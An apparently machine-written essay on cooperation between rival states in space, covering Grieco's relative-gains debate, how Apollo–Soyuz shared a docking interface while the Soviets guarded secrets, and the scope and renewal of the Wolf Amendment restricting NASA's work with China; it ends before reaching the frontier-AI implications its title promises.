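# Space cooperation between rivals, from Apollo–Soyuz to the Wolf Amendment, and what it implies for frontier AI

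## Why rivals fear helping each other: technology transfer, prestige and relative gains

States that compete for military strength or standing have sometimes worked together in space, most famously the United States with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. NASA signed a first agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1962, and the two governments signed a wider one in 1972. In July 1975 an American Apollo craft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit. The 1972 agreement lapsed in 1982. The Shuttle–Mir programme took American astronauts to the Russian station Mir from 1994 to 1998, and assembly of the International Space Station (ISS) began in 1998 with the United States and Russia as its main partners. In 2011 the US Congress adopted the Wolf Amendment, a clause in spending law that restricts NASA's bilateral work with China.

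*Rivals and Cooperation in Outer Space*, a master's thesis (Poulssen, 2016), starts from the question of why Washington would work closely with one rival in orbit but refuse even to consider working with another. A similar question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Any answer has to begin with what a state could lose by helping a competitor, and in space much of that risk comes from the hardware.

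### Rockets, satellites and crews

Space hardware is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with changes, carry a warhead to another continent. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on an adapted missile in 1957. Sputnik carried little more than a battery and a beeping radio, but, as Poulssen recounts, its flight made Americans doubt that their territory was safe from Soviet nuclear weapons. Armed forces also use satellites for reconnaissance, communications and navigation. When the superpowers negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in 1966, Soviet diplomats objected to any use of military resources in peaceful exploration. They gave way to the Western argument that militaries had first developed much of the equipment used for peaceful exploration, including the rocket.

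Soviet military and civilian space work also overlapped institutionally, with no clear line between them, according to *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. The study reported that the resulting secrecy made it hard to exchange even scientific information.

Crewed flight is also a prestige technology, which states pursue partly for the standing it brings. A weather satellite may do more good, but a person in orbit attracts more public attention, and few states can put one there. When Poulssen wrote, only three had ever launched anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment describes how both superpowers used their programmes to advertise their systems of government. American officials stressed the openness of a democracy, while Soviet officials credited socialism for their achievements and sent cosmonauts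 abroad as celebrities with a political message.

### The rival learns, or the rival looks like an equal

A state considering a joint mission may fear that its rival will learn something useful. This is the problem of technology transfer, in which equipment, designs, data or know-how pass from one side to the other, intentionally or not. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a modest project in joint data analysis could carry greater risks than a large project designed to limit them.

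The fear of technology transfer depends partly on what officials count as sensitive, and allies disagreed about this. France ran the most continuous East–West programme in space science, and its officials treated only technology with a direct military application as militarily sensitive. They were also more confident than the Americans that special packaging could keep a partner away from the contents. US definitions were broader, so American officials could see danger in a project that the French considered harmless.

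A state may also fear that cooperation will lead the world to see its rival as an equal, even if the two exchange nothing useful. American reports described the Soyuz as technically primitive, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that Soviet media had quoted US specialists on its "high technical qualities" and had implied throughout that the Soviet Union led in space flight. Critics of cooperation concluded that any joint mission presented the two countries as technological peers, and that Moscow would exploit that status.

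Losing know-how and losing standing call for different remedies. Engineers can seal a component so that nobody studies it, but a well-guarded mission may still give the rival propaganda, such as a broadcast of the two crews shaking hands. The symbolic stakes, good and bad, grow with a mission's size and visibility. Even a project too small to raise the rival's status may leak know-how.

### Absolute and relative gains

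Political scientists describe these fears more generally by distinguishing absolute from relative gains. A state's absolute gains are what it gets from cooperation, and its relative gains are what it gets compared with its partner. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars argued at length over which of these governs states' behaviour.

The optimists, whom the literature calls liberal institutionalists, relied on the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Steven Miller sets out a standard version in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1; if both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, losing 0 instead of 1, or 5 instead of 10. So both defect, and over three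 rounds each loses 15, when steady cooperation would have kept each player's loss to 3. Institutionalists saw cheating as the obstacle to cooperation, and argued that states can reach the better result if they expect to meet again and have international bodies to supply information and make promises more credible.

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that the institutionalists had missed an obstacle to cooperation that would remain even if nobody cheated. Grieco was a realist, a member of the school that explains world politics by the absence of any authority above states. Without one to protect it, a state must worry that a partner who gains more today will be stronger tomorrow. Grieco took this idea from another realist, Kenneth Waltz, who held that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" before they ask whether both will gain. If a benefit is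 split two to one, Waltz reasoned, the state with the larger share may use it to carry out a policy meant to damage or destroy the other.

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". He thought that some may seek rank for its own sake, but that all of them fear others will overtake them. In a passage that Lieshout (1992) quotes in *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco concluded that such a state will turn down an arrangement that offers it large absolute gains if it expects its partners to gain even more.

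He expressed the idea as a formula for the value, or utility, that a state places on a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. The gap lowers the deal's value to the state when the partner gains more and raises it when the partner gains less. Grieco likened k to a term in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races that represents how strongly one state feels it must match the other's weapons.

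Suppose that a joint mission is worth 4 to one state and 6 to its rival, and that having no mission is worth 0. (These numbers, like those in the table below, are illustrative.) The value of the mission to the first state is 4 − 2k, which is positive only if k is below 2. If planners restrict technology transfer so that the rival gets 4.5 while the first state still gets 4, the value becomes 4 − 0.5k, which is positive for any k below 8. A government with k = 3 would reject the open version but accept the restricted one, even though it trusts its rival no more. In general, when the partner gains more, the deal is worthwhile as long as k is below V/(W − V).

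| Illustrative case | V | W | Gap | Cooperation pays if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on transfer | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Limits that cost only the rival | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Limits that cost both sides heavily | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rival hands over 0.5 as compensation | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Waltz's split of two to one | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Limits on technology transfer help only if they leave the state's own gain largely intact. In the third row, they remove most of the mission's benefit to the state, so cooperation is no easier to justify than it would be without limits. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that overly strict controls could have this effect by cutting off the exchange of ideas in fields where Soviet scientists did original work. Compensation, shown in the fourth row, is another way to narrow a gap in gains. Grieco cites the 1968–70 negotiations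 over a Nordic economic union, in which Sweden made the plan more attractive to Norway by offering most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

Lieshout pointed out early that the formula accepts some deals the theory would reject. In his example, a state expects to gain 25 from a deal and its partner expects to gain 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule the state should refuse, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout's other complaint seems more important for space. He argued that gains and losses should be measured against what each side would have without a deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance and still join, because otherwise a common enemy would destroy it.

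Advocates of US–Soviet cooperation made a similar point about baselines. They told the Office of Technology Assessment that the question should be "who gets more of whatever they wouldn't have gotten otherwise" rather than "who gets more". Soviet planners could already read about American programmes in the open literature. Americans had few such sources on Soviet work, and by one estimate about 90 percent of the scientific and technical information they received from the Soviets came through official exchange agreements. A 1982 State Department study listed space among four agreements from which the United States benefited more. If that was right, the gap favoured America and a high k was a reason to cooperate. The argument applies much better to published science than to manufacturing know-how, which does not appear in journals and which worried the Pentagon more.

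### What makes a state mind the gap

The result depends on k, but the formula does not include what determines it. Grieco held that k is never zero, even between allies, but expected it to be low among states that have real assurance that they will not fight one another, such as the United States and Canada. Two critics tried to define more precisely when k matters.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but argued that the effect weakens quickly when there are more than two. The first row of the table shows why once we add a third state that takes no part and gains nothing. The state that earns 4 falls 2 behind its partner but moves 4 ahead of the third state, so the deal improves its position if it worries about both equally. Refusing also becomes risky, because the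 partner can take the same offer to the third state. Snidal further argued that relative gains matter much less when the underlying problem is not a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on a common technical standard often isn't one, since neither side profits by departing from the standard afterwards.

Space is hard to place on either side of Snidal's line. In the 1970s only two powers counted, which is the case he considered hardest for cooperation. More count today, but he allowed that relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom when a small number of states dominate, and space has fewer serious participants than most fields.

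In articles from 1991 and 1994, Robert Powell started from an analogy with economics, which Miller explains. A firm seeks profit under both monopoly and competition, but it behaves differently because its circumstances differ. Powell argued that states likewise always want absolute gains, and care about a rival's lead only when the rival could use it to hurt them later. Cooperation therefore depends on how much states would lose by fighting. An essay on E-IR, a website about international relations, summarizes Powell's prediction that cooperation is feasible when those losses would be large enough to prevent conflict, and unlikely when they would be small.

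Grieco treated k, the fear of relative loss, as part of what states want. Powell treats it as an effect of the security environment, including how easy it is to attack and whether one state's precautions alarm its neighbours, so it has to be explained case by case. Miller notes that repeated play of the prisoner's dilemma cannot explain it, because a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

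Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated each other in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

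The space record gives that last objection some support. War between two nuclear powers would ruin both, so on Powell's reasoning alone, small gaps should not have troubled Washington and Moscow much. American officials still worried about technology transfer, perhaps because a lead can be useful in bargaining or influence even without war. Lieshout proposed another source of concern about relative gains, the balance of power itself. He argued that a much stronger state can let its partner gain, but as two states approach parity, even a small addition to the other's strength looks like a threat. On this view, the United States would find it easier to be generous towards the weakened Russia of the 1990s than towards a rising China.

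Miller thinks the dispute is misconceived. He argues that any good states might fight over can be divided, and that a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other, so all gains are relative. This seems close to the truth for prestige, at least where prestige means rank, because two states cannot both be ahead. It is less persuasive for a measurement of the Martian atmosphere, which one state can use without leaving less for the other.

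Even scholars who thought Grieco had exaggerated the importance of relative gains left room for cases like crewed spaceflight. Robert Keohane, a leading institutionalist, expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation only where states pursue goods such as status, and Charles Lipson expected this only in security relationships. A joint crewed mission between nuclear rivals involves both status and security. Grieco said institutionalists who wanted to prove their theory should test it where it was least likely to succeed, such as in military dealings between East and West. Apollo–Soyuz was a civilian flight, but it is still a fairly hard test because it required two missile powers to open part of their spacecraft to each other's engineers.

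## What Apollo–Soyuz shared and what it kept apart

The engineers shared only a small part of their spacecraft designs, and talks about that part began well before either government had agreed to a joint flight. In July 1970 Thomas Paine, then head of NASA, wrote to Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposing talks on a docking mechanism that both countries' spacecraft could use. An accident had crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon three months earlier, and rescue became the official purpose. RussianSpaceWeb's *Origin of the Apollo-Soyuz project* points out that neither country could have rescued the other's crew, even with a spacecraft ready to launch, because their hardware and procedures did not match.

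The NASA team that flew to Moscow that October expected little, because American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had told them that the Soviets would talk at length and then refuse. But the Soviets showed them a good deal before anyone had negotiated rules about what to show. According to *The Partnership*, the official NASA history that Edward and Linda Ezell published in 1978, the Americans lay in the couches of a Soyuz simulator on their first full day while cosmonauts explained the instrument panel. Until then, the team had followed Soviet spaceflight only through American aerospace publications. After two days of technical talks, the two sides signed an agreement to set up working groups.

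The two sides did not settle on which spacecraft to use until 1972. Paine had suggested that a Soyuz could visit Skylab, the space station that NASA was building. Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, reports that the Soviets rejected this partly because they would have had to supply sensitive design information that the Americans might not match. Soyuz would also have been secondary to an American showpiece. For a time both sides preferred to send an Apollo to a Soviet Salyut station. That plan needed a Salyut with a second docking port, which had not been built, and Soviet officials withdrew it in April 1972. The remaining option was to dock an Apollo with a Soyuz. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement for the flight that May.

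### Two identical halves

Both countries already knew how to dock their own spacecraft. A probe on one craft entered a hollow cone on the other, so two craft with the same part could not join. Apollo's probe also blocked the tunnel between the craft, and astronauts had to remove it before passing through. In Moscow, the NASA designer Caldwell Johnson listed what a better system should do. A failed attempt should cause no damage and leave the crew free to try again, and nothing should ever stop the craft from separating. Crews should be able to cross through a clear passage without spacesuits. Any docking unit should fit any other of its class, and the design should suit the much larger spacecraft he expected in future.

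Johnson called such a mechanism androgynous, because neither half is male or female. He had proposed a version inside NASA in 1967, but the agency turned it down because the existing hardware was good enough. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the Soviet docking designer, had been working on something similar since 1968. Soviet officials later claimed the idea was mainly theirs, but Jenks concludes that the two sides came up with it at about the same time.

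In the finished system, each craft carried a matching unit with a movable ring that had three broad guides, or "fingers". One craft played the active role and extended its ring towards the other. The fingers of each ring slid into the gaps between the fingers of the other, which lined up the rings even if the approach was slightly off. Shock absorbers took up the remaining motion, and small latches joined the two craft loosely, a stage called capture. The active craft then drew its ring back in, which straightened the two craft and pulled them together. Stronger structural latches closed and pressed the seals together, making the joint rigid and airtight so that the crews could open the hatches. If the structural latches jammed later, small explosive charges could still separate the craft.

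Johnson wanted safety and a design that later missions could use, and none of his requirements concerned secrecy. The symmetry also had a political appeal. Johnson used to joke that neither country wanted to play the female part in front of the whole world. Jenks documents this appeal from the Soviet side. The Americans had first suggested fitting an Apollo-type cone into the Soyuz tunnel, but the Soviets would not accept the passive role or a lesser share of the engineering.

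The design did limit exposure, but as a by-product. It confined most of the shared work to the interface, the part where the two systems meet. Both sides had to know the interface, but each could keep what lay behind it private. Each country could build its own docking unit using its own methods and components, as long as the contact surfaces matched. In the spring of 1972, American and Soviet engineers spent a week in Houston drawing those surfaces at the same drafting table, and their drawings filled four sheets. According to *The Partnership*, one of the Americans joked that the drawings must have broken the conventions of both countries. Five later revisions added tolerances and minor refinements.

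The two sides did exchange some know-how in designing the docking interface. The Americans wanted four fingers on its ring and the Soviets wanted three. Johnson surprised the Soviets by immediately agreeing to three, and some of his colleagues accused him of giving in. The Soviets adopted the American latch design. Each side therefore learned how the other solved a docking problem. This was technology transfer in the strict sense, but both sides had agreed to share the mechanism.

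The hope of using the docking system again had less influence on the final hardware. In October 1973 NASA proposed widening the tunnel from 0.8 to 0.92 metres and adding latches so that bigger spacecraft could dock. This would have required a complete redesign, which the Soviets did not want to discuss while they were preparing for the flight. Critics later told the Office of Technology Assessment that a universal docking system made no sense on a spacecraft that would never fly again. Their objection looks weaker now, because Jenks traces the docking mechanisms in use today back to this one.

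### An airlock between two atmospheres

Apollo astronauts breathed pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz crews breathed ordinary air at close to sea-level pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo would have risked decompression sickness (the bends). Engineers judged it impossible to refit the two craft with a common life-support system, so NASA built a docking module, a small compartment that Apollo carried on its nose. Crews entered it from one side, closed the hatch behind them, adjusted the air and then opened the hatch on the other side, so the living compartments of the two ships were never all open to one another at once.

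The airlock was there to protect the crews, not to keep the rivals apart. The Soviets also changed Soyuz to make the crossing easier. The crew of Soyuz 16, a rehearsal flight in December 1974, flew in a cabin that engineers had adapted for air richer in oxygen. They lowered the cabin pressure to 540 and then 510 millimetres of mercury, about two-thirds of the pressure at sea level.

Fire safety rules on Apollo–Soyuz required each side to reveal more. Extra oxygen makes fire more dangerous, and NASA had lost three astronauts to a fire in a pure-oxygen cabin in 1967. It therefore insisted on certifying everything cosmonauts might bring into Apollo, including their cameras and the fabric of their flight clothes. The Soviets tested nearly all their electrical equipment for use in air that was half oxygen.

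### Working groups and their documents

The three working groups of 1970 had become five by the summer of 1972. Their meetings alternated between the two countries, and from April 1973 the project's directors also spoke by telephone every two weeks. *The Partnership* lists the business of each meeting, which shows how much a "narrow" docking project covered.

| Group | Subject | Examples of what the two sides exchanged or tested |
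|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight plans, crews and experiments | Orbits, onboard instructions, control-centre procedures |
| 2 | Guidance, control and tracking | How each craft holds its position, docking targets, outer surface materials |
| 3 | Docking system | Dimensions, latches, samples of the seals |
| 4 | Communications | Radio signals, cable links between the craft |
| 5 | Life support and crew transfer | Cabin air, fire safety of materials |

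The groups recorded their agreements in numbered "Interacting Equipment Documents", each covering a point where the two systems met. In principle, these documents set the limit of what each side would disclose, but the safety work repeatedly required information from deeper inside each spacecraft. Once docked, either spacecraft could damage the other by firing its thrusters at the wrong moment, so each side needed to understand the other's control system. At a meeting in Moscow in June 1973, the Soviets were "unprepared to and reluctant" to supply the agreed data on how Soyuz would control itself. The next month, one of their specialists made a special trip to Houston with the information.

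The two sides also exchanged safety assessment reports, which identified possible failures and explained why they would not endanger the mission. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet project director, was surprised by how much the American version contained. It described control problems on two earlier flights, Gemini VIII and Apollo 13. NASA could hardly expect the Soviets to be open about their failures if it was not open about its own.

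The flight showed that the worry about thrusters was reasonable. The craft docked twice, and in the second docking Soyuz was the active craft while Apollo was supposed to stay still. Apollo's side thrusters fired anyway, and the Soviets felt two hard jolts. According to the Soviet flight director, Alexei Yeliseyev, whose account Jenks retells, the Americans denied the firing until the flight data proved it. Syromyatnikov later said that the Soviets were not entirely blameless either.

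American equipment also flew inside Soyuz. NASA supplied and tested radios for the Soviets to install so that the two spacecraft could communicate. It also scheduled training for Soviet specialists at a New York State factory owned by Grumman, an aerospace company, and Soviet engineers watched tests of the docking seals at Rockwell, which built the Apollo spacecraft.

### Separate control centres and an order on secrecy

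Each crew took its directions from its own country throughout the flight. In an emergency the craft would undock, and each control centre would deal with its own craft. The two countries kept control separate because their vehicles worked differently. Ground controllers could steer a Soyuz through most of its manoeuvres automatically, whereas astronauts flew Apollo largely by hand, so a joint centre would have needed people who knew both systems thoroughly. Yeliseyev also recalled a rule that neither side could do anything that put the other's crew at risk. To make this work, each country placed specialists in the other's control room, and flight controllers attended lectures on the partner's spacecraft.

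The division of command did not satisfy everyone. The Soviets were already running another mission, having launched a crew to the Salyut 4 station in May 1975. On 2 July 1975 Senator William Proxmire, a long-standing critic of NASA, released testimony in which a senior CIA official doubted that the Soviets were "in good shape to handle two missions at once".

The clearest example of separation for secrecy is where the Soviets put their control centre. The Soviet space programme belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, whose design bureaus and institutes also developed missiles. On 29 December 1972 the ministry issued an order on how to receive the Americans. The Russian space agency declassified the order decades later, and The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* describes it. The ministry would create what amounted to a new control centre, open to Americans and the foreign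 press, at a secret institute in Kaliningrad, a suburb of Moscow. The institute had to isolate its defence work, limit American visitors' movements and prevent "unofficial contact" between them and its staff.

The order also required organisations in the project to list the employees who could work directly with Americans, and to take them off military work for as long as they did so. The KGB, the Soviet security service, would supervise the arrangements. Taking these employees off military work seems a shrewd precaution, because it reduced what an engineer could give away by accident in three years of meetings and dinners. But it also meant that the ministry lost some of its experienced people to a civilian showpiece.

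The Soviets also concealed whom the Americans were working with. NASA dealt officially with the Academy of Sciences, which according to Jenks had nothing to do with developing Soviet space technology. The Soviets presented Bushuyev as a professor connected with the Academy, but he was a senior designer at the bureau founded by Sergei Korolev, the father of Soviet rocketry, and had worked on missiles and spacecraft since 1946. The official American history, published three years after the flight, still called him simply "Professor." Georgy Tyulin, the deputy minister who managed the whole Soviet effort, never met an American during the project.

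These measures did not change the spacecraft. The Soviets protected their secrets through their choice of buildings, job assignments and false affiliations. The Americans had less need of such measures because their programme was more open. The Soviets built a test site for the project away from their secret ones, and it later became the permanent site for testing international missions.

### What NASA asked about failed flights

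The Space Review notes that the Americans demanded details of earlier Soviet failures, which Moscow rarely admitted in public unless cosmonauts had died. The most serious recent failure was Soyuz 11, whose three cosmonauts died during re-entry on 30 June 1971, five days after the working groups finished their first meeting in Houston. The crew were not wearing pressurised suits, which might have saved them. NASA had a direct interest in the accident because it was proposing to send its own astronauts into a later version of the same spacecraft.

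Soyuz 15 caused a new argument in August 1974 when it failed to dock with a Salyut station and came down at night after only two days. Proxmire demanded a complete safety review and said that NASA should not risk astronauts' lives for diplomatic benefits. By then the project had ways to find out what had happened. *The Partnership* recounts that Glynn Lunney, the American director, telephoned Bushuyev about the flight the day after its launch, and that the two men discussed it at length in Moscow over the following weeks. Bushuyev explained that Soyuz 15 had tested an automatic docking system that the joint flight would not use. When some readings went outside the permitted range, the crew had switched the system off as instructed. A Soviet general repeated the explanation to reporters in Houston that September.

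Lunney's team had reason to believe this explanation, which matched what they knew of the joint mission's equipment, but they still depended on the Soviets' word for much of what had happened aboard. The next flight, Soyuz 16, gave them something they could check, because the Soviets invited NASA to track it with its own ground stations. The Soviets also offered the launch date five days in advance, but then added the condition that NASA keep it from the press. NASA refused because it did not want to hide a joint activity from the American public. It gave up the advance notice and asked to be told nothing until the news was public. On the morning of the launch, a security guard in Houston took the first call from Moscow.

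The exchange remained uneven. NASA staff learned almost by accident that the Soviets planned to have a second Soyuz ready in case the first one failed. In April 1975, three months before the joint flight, a booster failure forced another Soyuz crew to abort their launch. NASA sent Proxmire a four-page account of the failure and said the joint mission would use an updated booster type that had already flown ten times. NASA was satisfied that the same fault would not recur, but Proxmire still opposed the mission.

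### What each side learned

American intelligence officers were asked about technology transfer more than once. In May 1973 Jack Swigert, an Apollo 13 astronaut who was by then a congressional staff member, asked a CIA briefer what technology the United States could gain from the project. The briefer answered "little or nothing", according to the CIA's *Briefing to the House of Representatives Science and Astronautics Committee* (1973).

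Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, gave Proxmire's Senate subcommittee a fuller assessment on 4 June 1975. According to the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), Duckett expected few technical benefits for the United States and said any benefit would have to be political. He thought the Soviets would gain little too, because so much information about Apollo was already public. Their main advantage would be seeing how efficiently Americans trained their crews. Asked whether the project would give away classified technology, Duckett replied that NASA was taking all necessary precautions. Proxmire remained unpersuaded and complained, in effect, that the United States had little to gain and the Soviets had more.

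Duckett spoke before the flight, and his answer on classified technology relied on NASA's precautions. In 1980, after the flight, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported "no evidence to date of any harmful effects" from a technological giveaway to either side in the joint space projects. That finding is useful, but the Soviet military industry worked in secret, so some harmful effects could have gone unnoticed.

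In 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment found that experts still disagreed about what the Soviets had gained from Apollo–Soyuz. Some believed that the Soviets had gained valuable information on command and control, including experimental systems that relayed data for the astronauts' safety, and had learned how Americans manage very complex projects. Others saw no gain that could have hurt American interests. The agency also cited broader work on scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union, which suggested that they gave the Soviets less that they could absorb and improve on than commercial dealings did. It added that nobody had studied this for space cooperation in particular.

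The two camps disagree more about whether the knowledge the Soviets gained mattered than about what it was. Duckett's training procedures and the critics' management techniques are both know-how that people acquire by working together for years, and a well-designed docking ring does not stop them from acquiring it. The ministry papers described in The Space Review are full of complaints about late components, and in November 1973 the minister criticised Bushuyev and his colleagues for failing to supervise subcontractors, so Soviet managers plausibly learned something useful in Houston. But the critics give no example of a Soviet weapon or spacecraft that worked better as a result.

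Through cooperation, each side also learned what the other lacked. The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) summarises a 1972 CIA bulletin about a joint working group on space medicine, which met under a related agreement. Soviet members had shown "great interest" in the suits Apollo astronauts wore on the Moon, and mentioned a pending request to buy several from the manufacturer. This supports the fear that the Soviets would use scientific meetings to shop for technology. But the CIA also learned from the conversation that Soviet suit development was behind, and noted in the bulletin that a Soviet Moon landing would need a suit of the American type.

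The clearest case of intelligence collection benefited the Americans. After the flight, the new National Air and Space Museum in Washington displayed a mock-up of Soyuz joined to an Apollo. One evening soon after it arrived, members of the US intelligence community came to measure it to calibrate their analysis of other Soviet spacecraft. Despite their satellites and listening posts, they had lacked some basic facts about Soyuz. The Soviet order of 1972 had protected institutes and staff, but a mission designed for television was bound to make the spacecraft's outer shape public.

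The evidence suggests that the Soviets revealed more new information than the Americans did, because they had kept more hidden. The Americans saw simulators, control rooms and engineers whose work had been secret for years. Most of what they gave in return was already public, apart from working methods and a small amount of hardware. NASA teams also brought IBM typewriters as gifts for Soviet secretaries, and Soviet engineers filled their suitcases with American toilet paper.

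### What the flight cost, and who gained standing

NASA put the cost of the project at $214.2 million. The Apollo spacecraft and its Saturn rocket, worth about another $100 million, were left over from the Moon programme and not charged to the project. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that NASA might also have had substantial support costs that it never charged to the project. The Soviets did not publicise their budget, so nobody could compare what the two countries had spent. American critics called the flight a "costly space circus" and thought the money should have gone to more fruitful projects.

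Their other charge was that the United States had paid for the Soviet Union to appear as its technological equal. This is largely right about how the organisers planned the mission. They sought parity even in small decisions. The craft docked twice so that each could take the active role, and each crew spoke the other's language. At the 1973 Paris Air Show, the organisers planned to put a joint model of the two spacecraft exactly halfway between the American and Soviet pavilions. The Soviets built a comfortable hotel for American observers beside their control centre, then closed it when the KGB and the Foreign Ministry objected that Houston had offered nothing as good.

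Both sides looked for an advantage where the symmetry was incomplete. The flight plan had the crews first meet inside Soyuz, which Yeliseyev considered a coup. The Americans objected too late to change it. When the hatches opened, the American commander, Thomas Stafford, held back, and the surviving picture appears to show the famous handshake on the docking module's side of the threshold. The Soviets later said it had happened in their spacecraft.

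The two countries were formally equal partners, but their spacecraft differed. Apollo was larger, carried three people instead of two, and had an onboard computer, which Soyuz lacked. In January 1974 the American trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported, based on conversations with astronauts, that Soyuz was in some respects less capable than Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft. The report offended the Soviets, and Lunney told his staff to stick to facts with the press. The Ezells argue that the comparison was unfair because Soviet designers had chosen automatic control for flights near Earth and did not need the equipment that took Apollo to the Moon.

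A joint mission therefore let Moscow claim equal status, but it also made that claim easier for others to judge. Soviet officials worried about this throughout, and the ministry papers show that they feared delays would embarrass the country internationally. They also had to accept more scrutiny than they were used to. After Soyuz 16, reporters could question a returning Soviet crew directly for the first time. Thomas Paine, whose letter had begun the project, later counted a more open Soviet space programme among its benefits.

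Much of the openness was temporary. The Soviet leadership knew that American television would show Apollo's launch live, and apparently did not want to look secretive by comparison. Soviet television showed a crewed launch live for the first time when the Soyuz lifted off on 15 July 1975, and did not show another live for many years.

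## What the Wolf Amendment forbids and how it has been applied

Apollo–Soyuz managers let engineers from both countries meet but limited what each side could learn. The Wolf Amendment instead cuts off funding for most bilateral work between NASA and China, so the problem of protecting a joint design seldom arises. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, wrote the amendment. Congress first passed it in April 2011 as one section of a large spending act.

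### What the text covers

The 2011 version applied to NASA and to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Congress later added the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy. Section 813 of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *NASA Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), lists all three and closely follows the wording of the existing restriction.

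Under that wording, the three bodies may not spend federal money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a bilateral policy, programme, order or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company. The House bill explicitly includes any company incorporated under Chinese law, which would cover the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. The ban applies long before any hardware exists. NASA's staff draw federal salaries, so an official who drafted a plan for a joint mission would already be spending federal money on it.

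A separate clause bans spending on hosting official Chinese visitors at any site that NASA owns or uses. Because this clause does not include the word "bilateral", it could apply even to an official Chinese delegation attending a multilateral meeting at a NASA centre.

Both bans restrict only the use of public money. An astronomer in California can work with colleagues in Beijing on a project that NASA does not fund. NASA has told researchers that they may run such projects alongside NASA-funded ones as long as they keep the two separate.

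### The exception

Congress can pass a later law that specifically authorises an activity. The other way round the ban is certification, which Congress added when it renewed the restriction in November 2011. NASA or one of the two White House bodies consults the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and then certifies two things to Congress:

- The activity poses no risk of transferring to China any technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security.
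- It will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

Under the House bill, the certification must reach four congressional committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity. It must describe the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, location and timing.

Accounts of the exception often give the FBI a larger role than the text does. In the foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), Wolf wrote that NASA needed authorisation from Congress and a certification from the FBI. Under the House bill's wording, either a new law or a certification is enough, and the agency itself certifies after consulting the FBI. The difference affects who takes the blame if a certified project goes wrong, because a NASA official must certify that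 there is no risk, while the FBI only has to give advice.

NASA could hardly have certified Apollo–Soyuz under the demanding "no risk" standard, because the two sides deliberately shared docking know-how. The exception better suits smaller, more passive activities, and NASA has mostly used it for those.

### Why Congress has to renew it

The Wolf Amendment is a rider, a policy condition that legislators attach to a spending bill, so it limits only the funds that bill provides. Congress funds NASA one fiscal year at a time, and the restriction would lapse if legislators left it out of the next bill. Wolf wrote in 2026 that Congress had reaffirmed it every year, under both Democratic and Republican majorities.

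The ban has lasted even though Congress has to renew it every year. A member who wanted to remove it would have to do so in a bill that also funds the Justice Department and much else, and few would hold up such a bill over contacts with China. Renewal has also let Congress adjust the text, for example by adding the certification route.

The ban continues while NASA depends on stopgap funding, because stopgap acts normally carry over the conditions of the previous year's acts. President Trump signed the act funding NASA for fiscal 2026 on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), but fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year act for the agency. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reported in November on the Senate's version, which was then still a draft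 for committee use (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science*, 2026). A House draft dated 8 December, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give full-year money to only a few parts of government, not including NASA, and extend stopgap funding for the rest to 19 March 2027.

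As introduced, section 813 of H.R. 7273 would add a second temporary ban rather than a permanent one, and Congress would still need the annual rider. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the bill on 30 January 2026. It is an authorisation bill, which sets policy for an agency instead of supplying its money, but section 813 restricts only funds "authorized in this Act". The bill authorises about $24.4 billion, and only for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September.

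### Why a third country makes a difference

The main ban covers only what NASA does "bilaterally" with China, so it does not apply to multilateral work. The Select Committee defends this as a targeted limit that leaves the United States free to work with trusted partners in larger groups. There is also a practical reason to exempt multilateral work, since China could otherwise push NASA out of an international scientific body simply by joining it.

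NASA has explained the boundary to researchers in a list of questions and answers that has been public since at least March 2013. The Select Committee's report summarises the list.

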